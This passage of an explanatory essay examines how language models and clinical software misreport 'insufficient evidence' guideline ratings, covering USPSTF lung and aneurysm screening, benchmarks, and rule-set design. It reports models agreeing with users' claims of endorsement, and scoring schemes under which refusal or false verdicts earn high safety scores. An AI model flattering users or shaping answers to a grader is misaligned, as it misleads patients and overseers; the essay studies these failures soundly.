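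The wording therefore had a small effect, and much of the disagreement occurred even when the question stayed the same. The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. In the positive version of these conversations, the user mentioned a friend's success, asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe and finally wrote, "I'll proceed with X as you recommended", whatever the model had replied. A model that did not correct this statement would be accepting an endorsement it might never have given. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues do not report how often an "uncertain" answer became a favourable one.

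A model may endorse a service for reasons unrelated to summarising or flattery. It may be repeating another organisation's recommendation, as with mammograms after 75. It may also have learned from scientists to generalise, since 54% of the original abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's full set contained a generalised conclusion. To tell these causes apart, researchers could ask the model a neutral question, give it the I statement and forbid outside sources. If it still endorsed the service, neither the user's opinion nor another guideline would explain the endorsement.

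### Making an absolute rule

Suppose a clinic asks a model to condense the guidance on aneurysm screening into one instruction for each group, and the model writes:

- Men aged 65 to 75 who have smoked: scan once.
- Men aged 65 to 75 who have never smoked: scan selectively.
- Women: do not scan.

The last line wrongly extends the D grade for women without risk factors to women who have smoked, for whom there is only an I statement.

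The format may cause this error, because each line needs an instruction and an I statement does not supply one. The model can leave the group out, write a longer line about the uncertainty, or borrow the instruction for a similar group. If the clinic asked for something short and complete, borrowing fits that request best. This explanation is an inference, supported indirectly by Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that models can broaden a claim when they shorten a text.

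Training could produce the same error if the judge accepts only "yes" or "no". As an invented example, suppose a developer turns the Task Force recommendations counted by Johnson and Gaissmaier into training questions but omits the eight C grades. The questions then cover 54 services to offer (A or B), 22 not to offer (D) and 58 with an I statement. The table shows the average score for a model that cannot recall any grades and always gives the same answer.

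| How the developer scores answers | "Offer" | "Do not offer" | "Evidence is insufficient" | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I statements left out; 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | **0.71** | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| I statements marked "do not offer"; 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0 | 0 |
| I statements left out; 1 point if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for refusing | −0.16 | −1.84 | −3 | **0** |
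| I statements marked "evidence is insufficient"; 1 point if right, 0 if wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 | **0.43** | 0 |

If the developer drops the I statements, "offer" is right for 54 of the remaining 76 services, so training favours "offer" when the model is unsure, including for a vitamin D test. If the developer marks I statements as "do not offer", that answer is right for 80 of 134 services, and training favours a false "no". A penalty of 3 points for wrong answers makes refusal the best choice. Small differences in scoring could therefore turn no recommendation into an endorsement, a rule or a refusal.

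Better recall would not solve the problem, because a model that recalled every grade would still score nothing for correctly reporting an I statement if the answer key said "do not offer". When the key includes "evidence is insufficient", the same model can get full marks by giving the answer that matches each service's grade. Calling everything uncertain would score only 0.43, so the extra option does not make constant hedging the best strategy.

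The example shows what such scoring would encourage, not that any company uses it. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a published evaluation, shows how a real score can hide the loss of a middle category. The researchers asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to check treatment recommendations for 500 invented patients with lung cancer. One of the four labels, "Partially Supported", meant that a drug suited the tumour but an oncologist needed to review the choice, for example because the patient was very frail.

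Across eight combinations of model and prompt, the models failed to give this label in 83.3% to 100% of the 60 cases that called for it. In one setup, GPT-4o labelled 31 of the cases "Supported" and 29 "Unsupported", yet it earned 90.1 out of 100 on the study's safety score. No component of that score required the correct label. One component, worth 5 points, was for not calling these cases "Supported", so "Unsupported" earned full credit.

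Ashrafi and colleagues call this failure "over-refusal", but the term is misleading because about half the errors in that setup were approvals. "Partially Supported" also differs from an I statement because the drug has evidence behind it and the doubt is about the patient. Still, the result shows that a model can turn some intermediate cases into refusals and others into approvals and still look safe on an overall score.

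Ashrafi and colleagues' findings also weaken the idea that models make false rules only because they lack a third option. The prompts defined "Partially Supported" and told the models that they could use it. The models in Polzak and colleagues' study could also choose "uncertain effect" but seldom did. Earlier training may have favoured definite answers, or the models may have found the intermediate cases hard to recognise. Ashrafi and colleagues also built a program with fixed rules, which gave the "Partially Supported" label correctly in 93% of the cases. But they designed the program around their own definitions, so its success does not show how clear the category is in practice. Two oncologists who labelled a sample of the cases sometimes disagreed about the boundaries.

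Some graders would also miss a false rule. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) criticises HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for penalising unsafe information only if clinicians listed it in advance for the question being asked. A model could therefore claim that experts advise against a test without losing points, if nobody had listed that claim.

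Sometimes the error is in the developer's instructions. If a developer has rewritten an I statement as "do not offer", a model that repeats the instruction has followed it correctly. The remedy is to correct the instruction, because training the model to express more uncertainty would leave the faulty rule in place.

### Can one model make all three errors?

A model might refuse one user, encourage another and write a false rule for a third, even though all three ask about the same service. The best evidence that wording can matter this much is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), in which Zhang, Cui and colleagues asked seven models about 240 high-stakes decisions on health, money, education and legal matters. They described the odds either as a gain ("60% chance of success") or as the equivalent loss ("40% chance of not succeeding"). The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

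The answer changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of comparisons. In 98.1% of these 2,153 changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". Most often (1,301 changes), a model was uncertain about the gain version and answered "no" to the loss version. In another 681, it answered "yes" to the gain version and was uncertain about the loss version. Answers switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons.

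In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers differed 34.32% of the time when the wording changed from gain to loss, compared with 7.12% when the wording stayed the same, so chance does not explain the result. When the prompt gave both probabilities together, the difference between the gain and loss versions fell to 6.68%.

That remedy does not work for an I statement, which has no figure to restate. The experiment also gave the models exact probabilities, so the uncertainty was about what to do, not about whether the evidence was sufficient. Refusal was not one of the three available answers. The study therefore makes it plausible that one model could make all three errors, but does not show it.

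A direct test would change only the request and keep the service and patient the same, for example the aneurysm scan for a 70-year-old woman who used to smoke.

| Request | Error it might produce |
|---|---|
| "Could an aneurysm kill me, and should I have a scan?" | Refusal, or referral without information |
| "A scan saved my friend's life, so I should have one too, right?" | Endorsement |
| "Write a one-line rule for our clinic on scanning women like this." | Absolute rule |

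The researchers would also ask a neutral question and repeat every request several times. To show that wording causes all three errors, they would need to find that the same model made each error more often with the matching request than with the neutral question, and that the difference was larger than the variation between repeats. They could then make the same requests about men who have smoked, for whom screening has a B grade. If the model was just as likely to refer these men to a doctor without giving any information, its referrals would have little to do with insufficient evidence.

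A clear result would show that wording triggers the errors, but not how the model acquired them. To test whether scoring during training contributes, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same questions but accept "evidence is insufficient" as a correct answer for only one of them. If that copy stated fewer false rules and endorsements about services it had not seen in training, the scoring would be a likely cause.

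## What happens when an insufficient-evidence rating changes?

A chatbot can also accurately report an I statement that the Task Force has since replaced. In 2004 the Task Force found the evidence on lung cancer screening insufficient, but since 2013 it has recommended yearly scans for many people with a long history of smoking. If a 60-year-old man who has smoked a packet a day for 30 years asks about a scan, a chatbot relying on the 2004 statement will tell him that experts cannot say whether screening does more good than harm. He may then go without a scan that the Task Force now recommends.

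### How lung cancer screening went from D to B

In 1996 the USPSTF gave lung cancer screening a D grade, recommending against it. In May 2004 it replaced the D with an I statement covering low-dose CT scans, chest X-rays and tests for cancer cells in sputum (coughed-up mucus), alone or in combination. The panel had fair evidence that these tests find lung cancer earlier, but only poor evidence that any of them prevents deaths.

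Four trials had compared more and less intensive screening with X-rays and sputum tests, and found no difference in deaths from lung cancer. But the researchers had screened everyone at the start, so no trial had an unscreened control group. Five Japanese studies linked X-ray screening to fewer deaths, although the people who came for screening may have been healthier to begin with. CT scans found more small tumours than X-rays, but no randomised trial had yet compared deaths with and without the scans.

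The panel knew more about the harms. Across studies, CT scans gave false alarms in 5% to 41% of people. Some of those people would need invasive tests or surgery. Among patients with symptoms, 1.3% to 11.6% died of complications after lung operations.

The National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), which later led to the rating change, had just finished recruiting. CancerNetwork reports that it enrolled 53,454 people between August 2002 and April 2004. They received three yearly screenings, by either CT scan or chest X-ray. Lung cancer deaths were 20% lower in the CT group, or 16% lower in a later analysis with longer follow-up.

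On 31 December 2013 the Task Force gave CT screening a B grade for adults aged 55 to 80 who had at least 30 pack-years of smoking and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year means smoking one pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The recommendation was based mainly on the NLST, according to I.M. Matters' *USPSTF recommends annual CT for patients at high risk of lung cancer* (2014).

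The current recommendation, the USPSTF's *Lung Cancer* (2021), also has a B grade but lowers the starting age to 50 and the smoking requirement to 20 pack-years. It draws on a second large trial, NELSON, which enrolled 15,792 people, about a quarter of them younger than 55. After 10 years, lung cancer had killed 181 people in the screening group and 242 in the control group. The panel also used computer models, which estimated that the new criteria would prevent 503 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people over a lifetime of screening, compared with 381 under the old ones.

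By 2021 the Task Force had seven trials of CT screening, but only the NLST and NELSON were large enough to detect a reduction in lung cancer deaths. The other five found no significant difference. A model that counted trials without considering their size might classify the evidence as conflicting, because only two of the seven showed a clear benefit.

### What the new grade left behind

The 2004 statement covered everyone without symptoms, while the B grade covers only people at high risk. The current recommendation doesn't cover a 40-year-old who has never smoked. The old I statement no longer applies to her, and the Task Force has not given people like her a D grade. A chatbot could still tell her that, according to the Task Force, the benefit of screening depends on limiting it to people at high risk.

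The I statement also covered X-rays and sputum tests, which did not get a new letter grade. The 2021 text lists them among tests that the panel does not recommend "because they have not been found to be beneficial". This wording is less neutral than the 2004 wording, but a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether good studies found no benefit or the studies were inadequate.

The same page also contains the words "insufficient evidence", but they refer to a different question. The panel could not tell whether choosing people for screening with a risk calculator would give better results than using age and smoking history. A program that recorded an I grade because it found those words would be wrong.

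A no-recommendation statement can also be replaced by advice against an option, as happened with the NIH panel's neutral statement on ivermectin in April 2022. NIH did not use the Task Force's letters, but this change corresponds to a move from I to D. Neither the person who heard in 2021 that the evidence was insufficient nor the smoker in 2004 could have predicted the next rating from that statement.

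### The letters changed too

When the Task Force changed its grade for lung cancer screening from D to I in 2004, it explained that it had adopted new criteria that based grades only on the quality of the evidence and the size of the effects. Its letters therefore no longer meant what they had in 1996, and the change does not show that the research had become more favourable.

They changed again in 2007. The USPSTF's *Standard Recommendation Language* sets out the wording in use in 2004, when the panel had two grades that made no recommendation:

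| Grade | Meaning in 2004 | Meaning now |
|---|---|---|
| C | No recommendation for or against routine use; at least fair evidence that the service can help, but benefits and harms too close | Offer the service to selected patients; small net benefit |
| I | Evidence insufficient to recommend for or against routine use | Evidence insufficient to assess the balance of benefits and harms; no recommendation |

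In 2004, both grades used the words "for or against", so readers could tell the grades apart only by the reason given.

A program that stores "C" without a date could apply today's meaning to a grade from 2004 and recommend offering the service selectively, although the panel had made no recommendation. If it used the old definitions, it could misread a recent C as no recommendation. A language model trained on documents from both periods might mix the two meanings. This could be one reason for confusing C with I, but Johnson and Gaissmaier's results do not show whether it happens.

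### An old example on the Task Force's own website

The Task Force's website still carries the 2009 article in which Petitti and colleagues proposed collecting four kinds of information to help clinicians when evidence is insufficient. In one example, they suggest that a clinician might decide against recommending CT screening for lung cancer "even to a smoker", because false alarms are common, follow-up can be invasive and few places offer the test.

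That was a fair reading of the 2004 rating, which was still in force at the time, but it now contradicts the B grade on the same website. The footer reads "Current as of: February 2009", but the text has no warning that the rating has changed.

The Task Force handles its old recommendations more carefully. A notice at the top of the archived page for the USPSTF's *Lung Cancer* (2013) marks the recommendation as out of date and names its replacement. This may be because the panel replaced the 2013 recommendation directly, while the 2009 article is about methods and uses lung cancer only as an example.

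The outdated page with the warning is also the less harmful of the two, because someone who follows the 2013 criteria will still scan many of the right people, while someone who follows the 2009 example may scan nobody. A search tool that favors official websites could retrieve either page, and both could be in a model's training data. An AI system could therefore give a wrong answer even if nobody had written anything false.

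### How often do conclusions change?

Cochrane reviews offer many cases besides lung cancer. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 16,501 reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and turned each into a question with the same three possible answers as in MedREQAL: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, is about six times as large as MedREQAL and includes successive reviews of the same question.

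Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the answer changed for 512 of them, or one in three. These form a second set, MedChangeQA, which records the latest answer and the most recent different one:

| Answer | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 152 | 221 |
| Refuted | 123 | 131 |
| Not enough information | 237 | 160 |

Every answer in this set changed, so the label totals are enough to work out how. The label went from "not enough information" to a definite answer for 237 questions and the other way for 160. The remaining 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

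The most common change was from uncertainty to a verdict, as with lung cancer screening after 2004, but almost a third of the changes were from a verdict to uncertainty. This can happen when, for example, a new trial contradicts earlier ones or reviewers judge the old studies more strictly. It is therefore a mistake for a model to treat "not enough information" as a temporary label that a future review will replace with "supported".

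The labels also make some changes look sharper than they were. In 2011, reviewers wrote that doctors needed large, properly randomised trials to find out whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019, they concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, but the benefit may be small and doctors have to weigh it against bacterial resistance. The label changed from "not enough information" to "supported", but a guideline panel reading the 2019 review might still make only a conditional recommendation, or none.

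### A labeller that confused "refuted" with "not enough information"

GPT-4o-mini labeled the full set by reading each review's abstract. A physician and a researcher with a background in biomedical engineering checked 100 examples and found 92% of the labels correct. A common error was mixing up "refuted" and "not enough information".

This mistake is similar to confusing a D grade with an I grade, and the model made it even though it had been given the reviewers' conclusion. Phrases such as "we found no evidence of a benefit" may partly explain the mistake, since they can describe either grade.

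The two checkers reviewed all 512 questions in MedChangeQA by hand and corrected the labels, so the counts in the table are more reliable than those for the full set. But they saw only questions whose automatic labels had changed between versions of a review. If one version found too little evidence and the next found good evidence of no benefit, but GPT-4o-mini mistakenly gave both the same label, the question would not have reached the checkers. MedChangeQA may therefore undercount I-to-D changes.

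### Do models give the old answer?

Vladika and colleagues asked eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 the questions without giving them the reviews. On the 512 changed questions, the share of outdated answers ranged from 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek V3). The abstract describes this as "consistent reliance on outdated knowledge across all models".

With three possible answers, however, random guessing would give the outdated one 33.3% of the time. Two of the eight models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3, gave it slightly less often than that. DeepSeek V3 gave it on only about 37 more of the 512 questions than random guessing would.

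A model may favour one answer whatever the question, so it should be compared with fixed strategies as well as with guessing. The table shows how often a program with no medical information would give the old and new labels if it followed a fixed strategy.

| Strategy | Gives the old label | Gives the new label |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always "supported" | 29.7% | 43.2% |
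| Always "refuted" | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Always "not enough information" | 46.3% | 31.3% |

A program that always answered "not enough information" would look more outdated than any of the eight models, and one that always answered "supported" would look up to date. A model could therefore appear to rely on old reviews because it is cautious, or on new ones because it is overconfident.

Vladika and colleagues mainly compare models by F1, a score that combines how often a model finds each label with how often it is right when it gives that label. They subtract each model's F1 on the old labels from its F1 on the new ones, and the results run from −4.8 points for Qwen 2.5 to +7.4 for Llama 3.3. But always answering "not enough information" gives a difference of about −5.2 points, and always answering "supported" gives about +4.8. Giving the same answer every time could therefore produce differences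 across most of the reported range.

Their paper also reports recall averaged over the three labels, which gives a fairer comparison. Recall is the share of questions with a given label to which the model also gave that label. Any strategy that ignores the question averages 33.3%. The eight models scored 35.3% to 39.8% on the old labels and 30.8% to 39.3% on the new ones, and six of them did better on the old labels.

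This suggests that most of the models leaned weakly towards older conclusions. Several did hardly better than guessing on the new labels. The models' main weakness on these questions was that they recalled neither version well, and their wrong answers were often ones that neither review supported.

The models' explanations are better evidence that old reviews contribute to the errors. Vladika and colleagues read many of these explanations and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong label. Some models cited Cochrane reviews that were a decade old. GPT-4o tended to write that "studies have shown" an effect without naming the studies, so the user has no date to check.

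Older reviews are also mentioned more often in training data because people have had longer to write about them. When Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training text for the title of every review in their set, the titles of older reviews tended to appear more often. The models' average scores on the full set were also lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for those from any year before it. Most of the newest reviews were published before the models' training data ended, so the training cutoff alone does not explain the drop.

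### Asking about a particular year

Some questions about past care should be answered with the old rating. Suppose a man who learned in 2012 that he had lung cancer asks whether his doctor should have offered him a scan in 2010. The Task Force's rating in 2010 was an I, so the doctor did not go against its advice by not offering one. A chatbot that applied today's B grade would wrongly suggest that the doctor had gone against that advice.

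Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether models can match advice to a year. They collected successive guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic, identified 721 changes, and wrote a multiple-choice question about each. The options were the current advice, the old advice, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know".

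GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.69% of the time and the old advice 15.05% of the time. These results look much better than those on MedChangeQA, but each question named the guideline's organisation and year, which patients seldom give. Those details made the questions easier in one respect, because they identified which version to recall.

When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, accuracy fell to between about a quarter and just over half of what it had been. They also asked models to judge both versions of a recommendation for every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew the dates would agree with the old version until the update and with the new version afterwards. GPT-5 did this in only 3.64% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.82%, which are probably two cases and one case out of 55. Each case required 54 answers, so a few wrong answers could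 have spoiled an otherwise correct pattern.

As with the Cochrane reviews, accuracy on current advice declined gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping suddenly at a model's training cutoff. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model has learned every rating published before the cutoff.

The study's filters limit what it shows about I statements. Guan and colleagues used one language model to extract the changes and another to check them. They instructed the first to leave out cases in which the older guideline "lacked specific guidance" and the newer one merely added clarification or detail. They instructed the second to reject pairs in which either recommendation was too vague to compare, with "controversial" and "case-by-case" as examples of vague language.

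These instructions do not exclude no-recommendation statements by name, so a few may have passed. But a change like the one in lung cancer screening would probably have failed another test. The checker had to reject any pair whose newer recommendation introduced a subgroup the older one did not mention, and the 2013 grade introduced limits on age and smoking. New evidence often answers a question for one group first, so the filter would tend to remove the kind of change that ends an I statement.

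Another difficulty is that the answer options had to be of the same kind, such as four treatments, and "the evidence is insufficient" fits badly in such a list. An "I don't know" option is no substitute for an I statement, because it means that the model lacks the answer, not that a panel found the evidence insufficient. The results are therefore mostly about replacing one instruction with another.

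### Does looking up the answer help?

A developer can let a model search for documents before it answers, which is known as retrieval. Guan and colleagues tried this with two research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni:

| Model | Tool | Accuracy on current advice | Accuracy on old advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20% | 29.56% |
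| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

The scores without tools are higher than in the main test (79.7% instead of 70.69% for GPT-5), so it is more useful to compare scores within the table. Retrieval helped most when GPT-5 used ToolUniverse to answer questions about old advice, but GPT-5 still got almost half of them wrong. On current advice, two of the four model-and-tool combinations did worse than the same model without a tool.

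Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the model found the right guideline but still gave the wrong answer. The model had also retrieved other documents through a web search, and Guan and colleagues attribute the error to conflicts between the sources. That explanation is plausible but is based on a single example.

Retrieval works much better when the model receives the right document and little else. In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points when they gave it the abstract of the relevant review. Vladika and colleagues also report an improvement when the prompt includes the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers. But they warn that a model may ignore a retrieved document and answer from what it learned in training.

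A broad web search is a poor way to find a Task Force rating. A search for lung cancer screening in smokers could return the 2021 recommendation, the 2013 one and the 2009 article together, and the model would have to work out that only the first is in force. The developer can avoid this conflict by directing the model to the Task Force's current recommendation, but the model still has to read the page properly, including the limits on age and smoking.

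A lookup of this kind returns the latest published rating, which may lag behind the research. The size of the lag depends on whether the panel is meeting and finishing its updates.

### The Task Force in late 2026

The Task Force normally meets three times a year, but it did not meet between March 2025 and November 2026. It missed meetings in July 2025, November 2025 and March 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS seeks to remake preventive services task force* (2026). A government shutdown prevented the November meeting, and the health department did not explain the other two absences.

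In April 2026 Health Secretary Kennedy told Congress that the panel had been "lackadaisical and negligent for 20 years", and his department invited nominations for new members. On 21 May he removed two of its leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis. *What's going on with the USPSTF?* (Becker's ASC, 2026) calls them the two vice-chairs, while *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* (Reuters) refers to a chair and a vice chair.

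Kennedy named eight new members in September, filling half of the panel's 16 seats. They include a family physician and a paediatrician, but also specialists in cardiology, gastroenterology and radiology. In the past, most of the panel's members were primary care doctors. Stein (2026) reported in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members on federal task* that critics fear specialists will favour more screening than patients need, leading to more false alarms and risky follow-up procedures.

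If the critics are right, some I statements could become recommendations without any new trial, because the members would accept weaker evidence of benefit. The new panel's first meeting, on 19 and 20 November, ended a gap that The Cancer Letter's *USPSTF convenes first meeting in over a year* (2026) puts at more than 18 months. The members questioned the invited experts' case for wider screening, which gives some reason to doubt that they would accept weaker evidence. But questioning experts is easier than voting against a popular test, and the panel has yet to build up a voting record.

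The panel also started on its backlog by taking up three recommendations that the previous members had drafted, on cervical cancer screening, unhealthy alcohol use and depression around childbirth. According to AcademyHealth, which cites *The Washington Post*, some members said that health department officials had made changes to the cervical cancer text, including removing references to race and ethnicity. Officials called the changes editorial, but members disagreed. The public cannot judge who is right without seeing both versions.

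Such disputes matter to anyone who relies on the ratings, because a change in wording may no longer reflect only what the panel found in the studies. AcademyHealth reports that all 16 members serve under conflict-of-interest waivers and that the agency supporting the panel does not plan to post their financial conflicts. Candidates previously had to sell holdings that created conflicts.

A draft on vitamin D and calcium supplements has been pending since 2024 and was not on the November agenda. Until the panel adopts a final version, its 2018 conclusions on preventing fractures remain its published position, including the I statement on higher doses. A chatbot that finds the draft should not present it as the new rating, because the panel can still change it. But a user deciding whether to take supplements would benefit from knowing that the conclusions date from 2018 and an update is pending.

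## How can a rule set record that there is no recommendation?

Suppose a clinic stores the Task Force's advice on aneurysm screening as a list of rules, and a doctor looks up a 70-year-old woman who used to smoke. The list has rules for men who have smoked, for men who have not, and for women with neither risk factor. It has no rule for her, because the I statement on women who have smoked contains no instruction to enter. The software still has to return something, and the result depends on its developer's default. If anything the panel does not recommend is treated as forbidden, the doctor will see "do not scan". If anything the panel does not advise against is treated as approved, the doctor will see "scan approved". Either result is a mistake caused by how the software handles a missing rule, even though every rule in the list is correct.

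### Two meanings of "does not recommend"

"The Task Force does not recommend the scan" is true of both a D grade and an I statement. To distinguish them, let R(scan) mean that the panel recommends the scan, R(no scan) mean that it recommends going without one, and ¬ mean "it is not the case that".

| Panel's conclusion | In symbols |
|---|---|
| A or B | R(scan) |
| D | R(no scan) |
| I | ¬R(scan) and ¬R(no scan) |

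Software that forbids by default infers R(no scan) from ¬R(scan), and software that approves by default infers R(scan) from ¬R(no scan). With an I statement, ¬R(scan) and ¬R(no scan) are both true, so a program that used both defaults would infer that the panel recommends both for and against the scan. A developer would probably notice that contradiction. A program with only one default gives a consistent answer, so the error is harder to spot.

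Logicians call this kind of default "negation as failure", because the program treats a statement as false whenever it fails to derive it from its rules. Explicit negation is stricter, since someone must have recorded that the statement is false. Negation as failure works well when a list is complete. If a railway timetable shows no train at 3 a.m., a traveller can conclude that there is none, because the railway lists every train. A list of recommended services is not complete in this way. A service may be missing because the panel advised against it, found the evidence insufficient or never considered it, or because the developer forgot to enter a rule.

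Permission is similarly ambiguous. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. An I statement leaves a scan weakly permitted, since the panel has not advised against it. A clinic could give strong permission by writing that its doctors may offer the scan after explaining the uncertainty. Neither kind of permission is a recommendation. The FLCCC treated weak permission as strong when it claimed that NIH had made ivermectin "an option".

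### One scan under three sets of rules

The clinic's list might contain these rules:

1. Man aged 65 to 75 who has ever smoked: offer the scan.
2. Man aged 65 to 75 who has never smoked: offer it selectively.
3. Woman who has never smoked and has no family history of aneurysm: do not offer it.

The table shows what five patients without symptoms would get under each default, and what they would get if the software stored the panel's conclusions as separate values.

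| Patient | No rule means "do not offer" | No rule means "approved" | Separate values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 70 who used to smoke | Offer | Offer | Recommended |
| Man of 70 who has never smoked | Offer selectively | Offer selectively | Recommended for selected patients |
| Woman of 70 with neither risk factor | Do not offer | Do not offer | Recommended against |
| Woman of 70 who used to smoke | **Do not offer** | **Approved** | Insufficient evidence |
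| Man of 58 who smokes | **Do not offer** | **Approved** | Not covered |

The two faulty versions give correct answers for the first three patients, so a developer who tests the software only on patients covered by a rule will find nothing wrong with either.

A rule set for several guideline bodies needs at least five values: recommended, recommended against, insufficient evidence, good practice and not reviewed. "Good practice" isn't needed for the aneurysm guidance, but it is needed for the advice to tell patients considering opioids about other treatments, which a program could otherwise confuse with an I statement.

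Some cases are still hard to classify with these five values. "Not covered" describes the 58-year-old man's situation better than "not reviewed", because the Task Force reviewed the topic but issued no conclusion for men his age. For thalassaemia, a panel may decline to recommend either a transplant or transfusions even though it knows a good deal about the risks, so "insufficient evidence" would be false. A developer could add a value for this situation, or use a general "no recommendation" value with a separate field for the reason.

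When the software finds no entry at all, it should answer "No record found", so that the doctor knows to look elsewhere. "Not reviewed" would be wrong, because it implies that somebody checked and found no review.

### What a record should contain

A value such as "insufficient evidence" is of little use without the details that limit it. A full record for the woman who used to smoke might look like this:

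| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | One ultrasound scan for abdominal aortic aneurysm |
| Purpose | Screening |
| Population | Women aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked or have a family history, with no symptoms |
| Issuing body | US Preventive Services Task Force |
| Date issued | 2019 |
| Conclusion | Insufficient evidence |
| Reason | Only one of four trials enrolled women, and it was too small |
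| Date last checked | The day on which staff last confirmed that the conclusion was current |
| Permitted response | Explain what is unknown and discuss the choice; do not attribute advice for or against the scan to the Task Force |

The purpose and population keep the software from applying the statement to a woman with sudden abdominal pain. The issuing body matters when organisations disagree. For a 77-year-old woman asking about mammograms, the rule set would hold separate records for the Task Force, the American Cancer Society and the American College of Physicians, and the software could report all three without merging them. The two dates would flag an outdated rating, such as the 2004 rating on lung cancer screening.

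The permitted response should have a separate field from the panel's conclusion because the clinic decides the response, and it varies between products. When the evidence is insufficient, a system that reminds doctors about overdue tests should do nothing, whereas a chatbot should explain the uncertainty if the patient asks. If the clinic only wants to send no reminder, a developer who enters "do not offer" as the conclusion misreports the panel's finding. Developers who later use the same data in another product cannot recover what the panel found.

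### When developers keep only the recommended services

In *Zero-shot learning to extract assessment criteria and medical services*, Luo, Tahabi and colleagues tested whether language models could turn the Task Force's guidelines into structured data for electronic health records. The structure has fields for age, sex, medical history, family history, social circumstances and the service. They gave 24 guidelines for adults to three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The models could extract every criterion and service from nine of the guidelines.

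Luo and colleagues used 24 guidelines, all with an A or B grade, because of the insurance coverage requirement attached to those grades. This limit is sensible for a system that reminds doctors about recommended care, since neither a D nor an I should trigger a reminder. But a developer who reused the data for a chatbot could not distinguish a service that the Task Force advises against (D) from one whose net benefit is unknown (I).

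The article also shows why a record needs a date. It covers guidelines that the Task Force had published by September 2022, but its example of labelled text quotes the 2013 criteria for lung cancer screening, which the Task Force replaced in 2021. Software using the 2013 criteria would exclude from screening a 52-year-old with a 25 pack-year smoking history who meets the current ones.

Luo and colleagues note that developers can compare their structure with FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format for exchanging health records. FHIR has a true-or-false element called "doNotPerform", which marks activities that staff should not carry out, and a list of codes for why a value is missing, such as "unknown" and "not applicable". Neither fits an I statement well. Setting "doNotPerform" to true would turn the I into a D, and setting it to false would make the scan look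 like any other planned activity. The code "unknown" would suggest that the panel's conclusion is missing from the record, when it is the net benefit that the panel does not know. A developer using this format would need a separate field for the conclusion.

### What does "(none)" mean?

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They used GPT-4o to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines, then tested eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, on conversations built from them. The database includes each guideline's title, publisher, date and country, so it has several of the fields an I statement needs.

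The difficulty is in how it stores strength. GPT-4o had to record the level of evidence and the strength of recommendation together in one field, and to write "(none)" if the guideline did not explicitly link them to the recommendation. At least four situations could produce that entry:

- the panel left a good-practice statement ungraded on purpose;
- the panel made no recommendation, so there was no strength to report;
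- the guideline does not grade any of its advice;
- the guideline gives a grade, but in a table or another section that the model did not connect with the recommendation.

A reader who sees "(none)" cannot tell which of these happened. Tan and colleagues do not report how many of their entries have this value or how many of those are no-recommendation statements.

The prompt also has no field for direction. Its fields are the recommendation's full text, strength, population, action and goal. If GPT-4o extracted the I statement on aneurysm screening, it could correctly fill in the population (women who have smoked), the action (scan for an aneurysm) and the goal (prevent a rupture). The action and goal would be the same for men who have smoked, for whom screening has a B grade. The full text would still show the difference, but a program that read only the shorter fields would find an instruction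 to scan the women.

In an example from the prompt, the original advice is to have a CT scan after treatment for early pancreatic cancer "ONLY" if unusual symptoms appear. The action field in the model answer reads "Perform a CT scan of the chest, abdomen, and pelvis." The population field mentions the symptoms, but the answer leaves out "ONLY", which implied that people without symptoms should not have the scan.

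Tan and colleagues handled missing information better in another step, which identified recommendations critical to patients' safety. If a recommendation was ambiguous or lacked context, the model had to mark it as critical and explain that it needed more context. This is also a default, and it may put harmless advice in the critical group. But unlike "(none)", the explanation lets a reader tell an uncertain case from a clear one.

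Clinicians and medical students checked 1,160 extracted recommendations against the guidelines and judged nearly all of them correct. This is good evidence that GPT-4o seldom invented recommendations, but little evidence of how it handled no-recommendation statements. The checkers assessed what the model had extracted, so they would not have noticed a statement it left out. They also did not count statements labelled "good practice" as core recommendations. A developer who used their standard to clean up the database would remove some of the ungraded advice that panels consider most obvious.

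### How the benchmark scores silence

Tan and colleagues measured adherence by giving each model the first part of a conversation and having GPT-4o judge whether the model's next reply reflected the recommendation. Adherence ranged from 21.8% for Llama 3 8B to 63.2% for GPT-5.

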